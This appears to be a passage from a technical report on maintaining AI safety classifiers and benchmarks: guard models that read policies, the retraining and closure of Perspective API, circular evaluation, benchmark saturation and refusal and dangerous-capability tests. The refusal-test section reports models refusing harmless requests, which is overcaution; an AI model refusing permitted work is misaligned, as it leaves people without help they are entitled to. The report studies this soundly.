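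Teams also have to decide whether to keep old examples when they retrain. Justen and colleagues warn that outdated comments can make a classifier worse on new ones, and one common method drops the oldest data at each retraining. In the Persian results, however, old examples did no consistent harm. A Llama 3 model that Bokaei and colleagues trained on tweets from all ten years scored 0.87 for 2021 and 0.90 for 2022, while the model trained only on recent data scored 0.91 and 0.88. The comparison is rough because the two models learned from different datasets.

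Teams can use drift alarms to decide when to retrain between scheduled dates. A simple alarm compares the words in this month's posts with those in the training data, which requires no labels. When Justen and colleagues ranked the words in each four-month block by importance, rankings from blocks further apart were generally less alike, and the pandemic block stood out. An alarm based on this comparison would probably have gone off in spring 2020. It could also go off during a football tournament, when the vocabulary changes but the classifier may still work well.

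Such an alarm detects only changes in P(*x*). If people start using "gammon" as an insult but use the word as often as before, the word counts stay the same. A new rule doesn't change the posts. Detecting either change takes fresh labels, so an alarm helps a team decide when to label but doesn't replace labelling.

### Guard models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier is never given the policy. Some guard models, however, receive it along with each item. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on its own list of harm categories, but *Llama Guard* (2023) shows how a developer can put other categories in the prompt, with descriptions or two to four examples of each. Google's ShieldGemma is another guard model, and the image tests in *PolicyShiftGuard* included ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4.

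OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes any written policy and reasons about whether an item breaks it. OpenAI says a similar internal tool lets it update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. This approach could remove much of the maintenance debt from rule changes, if the model follows the new text.

Guard models often don't adjust when their policy changes. *LPG* (2026) tested models on items that broke a rule, after deleting that rule from the policy so that "safe" became the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that *DynaGuard* (2025) describes as built for user-defined policies, switched in only 36%. Its training had apparently left it with rules that the prompt did not override. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, accepts a policy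 as context but keeps its own fixed categories, according to *AdaGuard* (2026).

New prohibitions, such as a platform's rule against a new kind of abuse, seem harder for guard models to apply than new permissions. In *SingGuard* (2026), the most accurate version of the guard model was right 72% of the time when the policy allowed something normally unsafe, but 57% of the time when it banned something normally safe. A general model of similar purpose was right only 38% of the time on those bans.

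The wording of the policy also affects the verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had general language models judge records of AI agents' actions against a safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each new version meant the same. Moving the exceptions to the front changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts 9.1 percentage points more often than rerunning the original prompt did. For Gemini 3 Flash, restructuring the sentences changed verdicts 10.4 points more often than a rerun did.

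Rewording changed the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts no more often than rerunning an identical prompt, which changed 6.3% of them. All the models responded in the right direction when the researchers made the policy more lenient, so they were using its content. Better models may solve much of the wording problem, but one frontier model is limited evidence.

When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of this was ordinary variation, since the most affected model, GPT-5.4-mini, also changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical prompts. Recording the version in a log is still safer than including it in the text the model reads.

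A policy prompt therefore needs maintenance of its own. *GrandGuard* (2026) reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.90 when it was given a policy written for the risks that elderly people face with chatbots. The policy listed the same 50 types of risk that the researchers had defined for the project, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. But if most of a system's accuracy comes from a few pages of text, a careless edit can quickly remove it. Developers may also copy policies from one another. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offered ready-made policy prompts, and a developer who pastes one into a product will have to watch for later revisions.

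*Persona Guardrail* describes a way to control such edits. The system enforces a frozen copy of the policy while developers make changes on a clone. The new version must meet set targets for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. It then runs in shadow mode, where it is applied to a sample of real traffic without affecting users, and developers examine cases where its decisions differ from those of the active policy. If the new version fails, the old one stays in force.

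These checks still require labelled examples, and a rule change makes some of those labels wrong, as it does for an ordinary classifier. OpenAI ran into this when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a moderation dataset from 2022, and had to adapt one of its current policies because the rules had changed since the dataset's release (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). A test set of a few hundred items takes much less work to relabel than a training set of tens of thousands, which reduces the maintenance debt but doesn't eliminate it.

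A model that reads the policy can also have outdated knowledge of language. A clause against ethnic insults is little help if the model doesn't recognise a new insult. The policy's owners can add the word to the prompt, but they then have to maintain a list that can go out of date just as a blocklist can.

Ordinary classifiers are also worth keeping because they can be more accurate and use less computing power. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model gave the right verdict under every supplied policy for 46.3% of items. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would score only 48%, so this result doesn't mean that half of its individual verdicts were wrong. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Reasoning about each item also took up to 16% of total computing power in some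 of OpenAI's recent launches.

To limit expense, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content its reasoning model reviews in areas such as biology and self-harm. Those classifiers are still trained on old examples. If one misses a post because the slang is new, the reasoning model never receives the post, even if its policy is up to date.

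## When a shared classifier changes or closes: Perspective API

Many organisations send text to a classifier that another company maintains, so they have no say in when it changes or how long it lasts. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is the best-documented case. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw will shut the service down after 31 December 2026.

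### From comment sections to AI research

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate readers' comments. At *The New York Times*, a team read about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. Perspective let the moderators sort comments by score and handle the likely harmless ones together. By February 2021 the service was processing 500 million requests a day, Jigsaw (2021) reported, and the *Times* was opening about a third more articles to comments. Other sites used the scores to warn people before they posted.

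*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw made the training labels. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings. Perspective's score therefore estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Jigsaw advised against using Perspective for fully automated moderation or for judging a person's character.

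Researchers adopted the service too, since it was free, fast and easy to use. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline when testing toxicity or hate speech detection | 83 |
| To evaluate the outputs of language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
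| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

In 140 of these papers (61 + 50 + 29), Perspective was the measuring instrument or filter, so its mistakes could pass directly into the results. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers' database search missed 12 papers that they later found by following citations, and they could not obtain the full text of another 57 candidates.

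### Silent retraining

Jigsaw periodically retrained Perspective and served each new model at the same web address. A user who sent the same sentence a year later could get a different score with no sign that the model had changed. Early models had public version numbers, and Rieder and Skop list the sixth toxicity model, from August 2018. But users could not request an older version, and Jigsaw, which announced changes in an online group, said it could not announce every update there.

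Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes to Perspective affected RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings, or prompts, from the web. Researchers have a language model continue each prompt and then score the continuation with Perspective. The dataset came out in 2020 with a Perspective score for every prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. They report a 49% reduction in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

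Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 after the classifier was retrained. A prompt about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several prompts containing obscenities joined into unusual compounds scored higher than before, with one rising from 0.11 to 0.89. These were the largest changes and may not be typical, but nearly all of them look like corrections. Retraining had improved the classifier, but the downloadable dataset still contained the errors from 2020.

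### How a small change in score alters a result

Most studies use a threshold to turn the score into a label. If the threshold is 0.5, a comment whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.48 after retraining changes from toxic to non-toxic, while one whose score falls by the same amount, from 0.95 to 0.91, keeps its label.

The effect of retraining on a study depends on how many items score close to the threshold. In an invented example, an evaluator scores 1,000 outputs from each of two language models. Jigsaw then retrains the classifier, which lowers every score by 0.04.

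| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that first scored above 0.54 | 70 | 85 |
| Outputs that first scored above 0.50 and up to 0.54 | 30 | 5 |
| Toxic share before retraining | 10% | 9% |
| Toxic share after retraining | 7% | 8.5% |

The two models swap ranks even though their outputs have not changed. Copying old results makes this worse. A researcher who takes model A's 10% from an earlier paper and scores model B today will report that B is less toxic, even though today's classifier would rank A as less toxic.

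Something similar happened in HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that adds new language models over time. HELM kept each model's toxicity result from the date of scoring. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of all 37 models. The share of outputs classed as toxic, HELM's main toxicity measure, changed for 13 models, which altered the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090 and rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 but dropped three places.

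Many of the models had such similar scores that a change of less than 0.02 was enough to move a model twelve places in the ranking. The least toxic models hardly moved, so HELM's users could still have identified them. Several of these models came from Cohere, where the researchers worked. HELM was only about six months old at the time.

Rescoring GPT-3's old outputs had a larger effect. Pozzobon (2023) reports in a separate summary that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62. This measure takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it over the prompts. A newer model that scored 0.62 might therefore have seemed a clear improvement over GPT-3's old score when it was no better.

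Researchers also mixed scores from different dates within a single test, by scoring new outputs but keeping the 2020 labels that divided the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity rose again, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because harmless prompts like the one about the football club were no longer in the toxic group. Such prompts tend to have harmless continuations, which had been lowering the group's average.

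The problem affected recent research on making language models less toxic. UDDIA, a method published a few months before the rescoring, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper and 23.6% after rescoring. The paper had taken its results for competing methods from an earlier publication. When all the methods were rescored, UDDIA compared less well with the others than it had in the paper.

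A fixed threshold can also correspond to different chances of toxicity on different sites. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection, then on a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same score gives odds of (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.12, or a chance of about 11%. This assumes that the site's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's collection.

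### The case for retraining

If Jigsaw had never retrained Perspective, old and new scores would have been comparable, but the service would have kept its known faults. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares it with version 5, which performed much more evenly across such terms after Jigsaw worked to reduce the bias. New slurs and spellings would also have made a frozen classifier less accurate each year, as in the drift experiments described earlier.

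*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one major update, a model that reads text byte by byte instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary. This makes it better at recognising disguised spellings. Jigsaw used the model to add ten languages in December 2021 and planned to move the existing languages to it later. If English had moved by 2023, that could explain why the compound obscenities scored so much higher, but Jigsaw released no version history that would show whether it had.

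Results in the same paper suggest how a maintainer could overlook an update's effect on researchers. On Jigsaw's English test data, the existing service had a ROC-AUC of 0.974 and the larger new model had 0.977. ROC-AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks comments. A new model can rank them almost as before and still give lower scores throughout, which would move thousands of items below a threshold.

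Jigsaw was also more open than most providers, publishing training data, code, research papers and evaluations of its own models' bias. Outsiders can rarely examine large internet companies' moderation tools, and Rieder and Skop call Perspective an exception in many ways. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this openness is one reason Perspective's failures are so well documented, and that the amount of criticism doesn't prove it was worse than closed competitors.

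The stronger complaint is that Jigsaw replaced old versions of Perspective instead of keeping them available by version number. Keeping them would have let researchers repeat earlier measurements while publishers used the latest model. It would also have added to the cost of a free service whose main purpose was comment moderation.

### One tool as labeller, filter and grader

Retraining at least gives a classifier's errors a chance to come to light, because the scores change. Errors can stay hidden for much longer when researchers use one classifier at several stages of building a language model. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags harmless posts in a certain dialect and misses insults written in coded language. Its mistakes can then pass through four steps:

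1. Researchers score a collection of posts and publish the results as labels. The dialect posts become "toxic" examples and the coded insults become "non-toxic" ones.
2. A developer removes everything the classifier flags from a language model's training data. The dialect posts disappear and the coded insults stay.
3. The developer trains the model on what is left. It seldom writes in the dialect, and it sometimes produces coded insults.
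4. An evaluator grades the model's outputs with the same classifier. The coded insults pass, and there is too little dialect to cause many false positives, so the model gets an excellent result.

People reading the outputs could have noticed the insults, and testing the model on the dialect would have exposed the other fault. The classifier can't detect either fault because it repeats in grading the mistakes it made in filtering. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and find it in some of the field's most influential resources, including RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier trained on Perspective's labels has the same problem, since it will score well by copying them, errors included.

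Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested part of this process at DeepMind. They used Perspective to filter C4, a web collection from which a blocklist had already removed many harmless pages, and trained language models on what remained. They chose Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. When the models had no prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective fell from 16% to 4%.

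Some of that improvement was real, since human raters also found the outputs less toxic after the researchers applied filtering and other methods. On average, their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores. But once those methods had made a model much less toxic, the raters often disagreed with the remaining high scores, so further reductions in the score were weak evidence of further progress.

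The main damage from filtering showed up only when Welbl and colleagues measured how well the models predicted various kinds of text. Filtering had disproportionately harmed their predictions of text by and about marginalised groups. A low toxicity score can't reveal this loss, because a model that never mentions a group produces nothing about it for a classifier to flag.

Filtering with one classifier and grading with another avoids circularity only if the two learned from different judgements. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier to filter the models' outputs, specifically to avoid using Perspective for both tasks. But they trained it on Civil Comments, a dataset published by researchers at Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, so the two classifiers may well have shared some errors.

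Google's PaLM 2 language model may be another example. According to *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), Google's technical report mentions using Perspective scores in training. The paper found that PaLM 2's safety ratings correlated with Perspective's scores on 12,700 generated texts, and conjectured that PaLM 2 had inherited Perspective's calibration flaws. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since the two would also agree if both worked well.

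Nobody has counted how many language models used Perspective for both filtering and grading. Hartmann and colleagues show in their review that both uses were common, but they describe their evidence for the self-reinforcing effect as qualitative.

### Closure and the score archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gave users until February 2026 to request access or a larger quota, and until the end of the year to stop relying on Perspective API. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and its mission has shifted to new challenges.

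That argument is reasonable for comment moderation. Language models can now judge a comment against a site's own rules, and staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have recommended that users of its Perspective plugin switch to its language-model plugin. A site that switches has to set a new threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier isn't equivalent to 0.7 from another, but after that it has little need for the old scores.

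The closure is a harder problem for researchers. Pozzobon and colleagues advised them to rescore all the outputs in a comparison on the same version of Perspective. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to do this for a new model or check published results by rerunning the same test, however capable the alternatives are.

Hartmann and colleagues have therefore built an archive. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they sent Perspective 77 public datasets, containing about 6.2 million records, and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the records that failed were in languages Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive holds each record's identifier, the date and time of the request and, if scoring succeeded, six scores, including toxicity, insult and threat.

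The archive preserves Perspective's scores from mid-2026 for a large body of known text. A researcher can run a new classifier on the same text and see where the two disagree, or check whether a dataset's older published scores had gone out of date by then. About a third of the records come from Civil Comments, so an overall agreement figure would mostly reflect English and a few large datasets.

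The archive can't score new text or recover the versions of Perspective that produced the results of 2020 or 2023. Perspective doesn't report a version number, so it could have been updated during the three months of scoring. The archive leaves out the texts themselves to respect the datasets' licences and access restrictions. Users have to fetch them from the original sources, where some posts may no longer exist. The scores also don't explain Perspective's biases. Details of its annotators and labelling might explain them, but Jigsaw has not released those details. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to publish its model versions and annotation guidelines before they are lost.

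### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own the tools they measure with. They propose ten requirements, five technical and five about governance:

| Requirement | What the successor's maintainers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind each result, and give every release a version that others can cite |
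| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Let the tool take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of control by any one company, and separate from what it evaluates |
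| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling instructions to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish continuing independent audits and the changes made in response |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's exit can't end the service |

They find that no existing classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories. Its model name ends in "latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind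 that name. Researchers who moved to it would still depend on a single company.

Hartmann and colleagues object that guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let whoever writes the prompt define harmful content. They also object that people record prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw recorded versions of its models. This second objection is their weakest, because it concerns users' habits. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and publish the exact prompt, which nobody outside Jigsaw could do with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues themselves recommend using open models with clear versions until a successor exists, preferably alongside human labels.

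Some of the requirements are also hard to combine. A classifier that considers the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation needs more personal data, often about people who are already targets of abuse. Publishing annotators' backgrounds raises a similar privacy problem. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and concede that their list mainly reflects researchers' priorities. They have not tested any successor against the list or estimated what one would cost. Research grants usually end long before a shared classifier stops needing upkeep, and the proposal doesn't yet identify who would pay for it after a grant ends.

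## Saturation: when tests stop separating models

As models improve, a test can stop separating them even if nobody changes its questions, its grader or the policy behind it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The best model in the 2021 paper that introduced the original problems solved 6.9% of them. Five leading models of 2025 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. All five are clearly good at such problems, but the scores can't show which is best.

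### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and are also approaching the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close but still well below that maximum, they call it stagnated. On LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly add new questions, the top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another, at about 79%.

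A stagnated benchmark can recover if a new kind of model scores higher than the others, whereas a saturated benchmark leaves no room for higher scores. Stagnation can also come from the test itself, as with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some of the grading code rejected correct solutions.

The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, since models can all outscore people and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation isn't always a fault, because if every leading model passes a sound test, the models may have mastered the task. Maintenance debt builds up when people keep using a saturated test's scores to rank models or to decide whether a model is safe.

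### How the saturation index works

Suppose a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly. A different sample of similar questions would give a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how large such differences typically are:

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*).

Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions, *n*, with a smaller "effective" number, *n*^α. They normally set α to 0.5, which gives the square root of *n*, so a test of 400 questions counts as if it had 20. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest ones would rarely look saturated, however close the scores were.

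The index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty in both:

SE_Δ = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α).

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives the normalised gap, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE_Δ, which measures how large the gap is compared with chance variation. The saturation index is then *S* = exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. The researchers divide it into five levels, to which the last column adds the matching values of *R*:

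| Saturation | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

In an invented example, the best model scores 99% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth best scores 97%. The numerator of the standard error formula is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.039.

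| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 20 | 400 |
| SE_Δ | √(0.039 / 20) = 0.044 | √(0.039 / 400) = 0.0099 |
| *R* | 0.02 / 0.044 = 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.0099 = 2.03 |
| *S* | 0.81 (high) | 0.02 (low) |

The choice of α determines whether the two-point gap is statistically significant. With α = 1, the formula is the standard statistical one, and the gap is just large enough to pass the usual 95% test, which requires *R* to exceed 1.96. With α = 0.5, the same gap fails that test and looks like noise.

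Some discount is reasonable because questions on a test often resemble one another, and small changes in the prompt or settings add errors that the ordinary formula ignores. But the square root is a compromise chosen to stop large benchmarks from dominating, not based on any measurement of those errors. It also discounts large tests more heavily, since 100 questions count as 10 but 10,000 count as 100.

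### How far to trust the index

Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures for five benchmarks, which makes it possible to see what α = 1 would do to real cases:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | *S* with α = 0.5 | *S* with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
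| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The order of the five stays the same, but the levels change a lot. The full sample shows a similar pattern. The benchmark rankings at α = 0.5 and α = 1 had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed at the same level. The index is therefore good for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but much weaker for counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

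Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, suggest that α = 0.5 is too cautious. The benchmark's *R* of 1.23 is below 1.96, so the top five models are statistically indistinguishable by the study's 95% criterion. Yet their scores differ by more than 11 points on 2,500 questions, and the researchers describe the benchmark as strongly discriminating.

The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions, but the models answer the same ones. In the invented example, the best model misses 4 questions and the fifth best misses 12. If those 12 include the same 4, the models differ on 8 questions, and the best model got all 8 right. If the models were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur only about once in 128 times. Comparing answers question by question can therefore separate models even on a test that scores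 as highly saturated on the index.

Questions that every top model answers correctly can still provide some information about the models' capabilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes using a judge to compare two models' answers to such questions. These comparisons helped to estimate the capability of newer models, though they helped less with stricter definitions of a saturated question.

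Finally, the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It has no outside estimate of the highest achievable score, so it uses the best score so far instead. As a result, LiveBench has the highest index of the five even though the top models still fail about a fifth of the test.

### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their sample from the benchmarks that major developers used in their reports between January 2022 and November 2025. Nearly all of them test capabilities such as maths, coding and reading. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. "Nearly half" is a rough figure, because the 29 include stagnated benchmarks like LiveBench and every index would be lower with α = 1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes from the result that close scores don't prove a benchmark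 invalid, but they make small differences weak evidence of a real gap in ability.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than 60 months old compared with 42.9% of those less than 24 months old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. More than four in ten of the newest benchmarks had already lost much of their power to separate the best models, which is more striking for anyone planning upkeep than the difference by age.

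The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the index from many properties at once, including language, answer format and how often people cited the benchmark. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Age probably matters because developers have had longer to work on an old test and because more generations of better models have taken it. The study can't separate these causes.

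The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If the invented test above had 40,000 questions instead of 400, the same scores of 99% and 97% would give an index of 0.13 instead of 0.81. The researchers' advice to write more questions is sound, because larger tests detect smaller differences. But this follows from the arithmetic, and the regression adds little support.

Some design choices that people expect to delay saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better at comparable ages, and a few, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated after long use.

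The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models, many of them small, on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They called a benchmark saturated if the best model scored less than 5% of the score range above the median model, and only four benchmarks met that definition. A test that can't rank the leading models may still be useful to a company choosing between small ones.

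Frontier models are harder to assess when developers choose not to publish benchmark results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no results for MATH-500 or the older knowledge test MMLU. Saturation is a likely reason, but a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or an unflattering result.

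### Private test sets

Many benchmark makers keep their questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But their sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones.

Four private benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy reduces the risk of saturation. If private benchmarks became saturated as often as the whole sample did, about 48% of the time, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Even that result, on a simple count, would not have met the usual 5% standard for significance. If secrecy halved the risk, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

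Keeping tests secret is sensible because it protects against leaked answers, but it doesn't stop models from getting better at the task. OpenAI has never published the 60-question biology test it built with Gryphon Scientific. It considers the test free of contamination but still thinks the test may be saturated.

### Ceilings on refusal tests

A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and counts the share of replies that are safe. A score close to 100% may mean that the model behaves safely or that the requests were too easy.

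OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the same model's scores on an old test and a harder new one. For sexual content involving minors, the model scored a perfect 1.000 on the old test and 0.854 on the new one, where about one reply in seven broke the rules. For requests about non-violent crime, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.826. OpenAI chose the new conversations to be difficult, so these failure rates are much higher than users would see, but they show that the perfect scores depended on the questions.

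A model can also reach the ceiling by refusing too much, since one that refused every request would score 100%. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that four models avoided unsafe replies in at least 99% of cases on the standard test but complied with only 90% to 93% of harmless requests. Desai and colleagues also found that, among their 53 models, those that scored higher on refusal tests tended to score lower on tests of unnecessary refusal. A refusal score at the ceiling therefore means little without the model's score on harmless requests.

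Good results on one refusal test may not carry over to another either. Desai and colleagues compared how different refusal tests ranked the same models and found that the correlations were often close to zero or negative. They caution that refusal may have several distinct parts, so the disagreement doesn't prove the tests are bad. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HELM Safety benchmark with 81 models, likewise warns that it is often unclear what such scores measure.

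Refusal tests are usually too small to detect rare failures. Suppose one model gives an unsafe reply to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and another to 1 in 10,000. On a test of 400 requests, the first has a 67% chance of a perfect score and the second a 96% chance. Both will get perfect scores about 64% of the time, in which case the test won't show the tenfold difference in their failure rates.

A much larger sample of ordinary use can measure such rates, even though the scores look saturated. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the last reply. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguards applied. OpenAI can compare the remaining rate, about 466 violations per million replies, with the next model's. The estimate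 depends on an automated labeller and on users continuing to ask for similar things.

### Ceilings on dangerous-capability tests

Developers set a threshold for a test of dangerous capabilities, often based on how well human experts do. A model that scores well below it probably lacks the capability. A high score is harder to interpret, because a test covers only part of what a real attack requires. Once models reach the maximum score, developers can no longer use the test to show that the capability is absent.

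OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It used three cybersecurity tests and reasoned that a model with "High" capability would do well on all of them, but that doing well would not prove a model had that capability. GPT-5.4 passed the threshold on each test. OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had High capability, but applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

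A developer in this position can accept the higher rating or look for a harder test. OpenAI did both with its next major model, Astra. In August it said only that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The company based this conclusion on harder tests: newer benchmarks, attempts by its own experts to have the model break into well-defended browsers and operating systems, and outside testing.

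Safety training can lower a model's test score, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. On the 60-question biology test, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the experts' threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%. The adjusted score is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of those 16 wrong. But the unadjusted score puts Astra below the threshold when its ability may well reach it, so refusals can make a test look further from saturation than it is.

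Developers don't always use "saturated" in the sense defined by Akhtar and colleagues. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether models can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, may be approaching saturation too. Astra scored 48% on it, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. Unless many of the questions are faulty, both scores are far below the highest achievable score. But both are above the experts' threshold of 36.4%, so the test can no longer provide reassurance about a model like Astra, whatever its exact score.

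### How OpenAI has replaced its tests

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show how it has dealt with saturated tests. The best-documented example is the replacement of its standard test for disallowed content. By December 2024, models were scoring 0.99 or more on the refusal test then in use, and OpenAI had added a harder version. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote that its standard set no longer gave "a useful signal of incremental changes" and introduced the Production Benchmarks, a set of long, difficult conversations modelled on real use.

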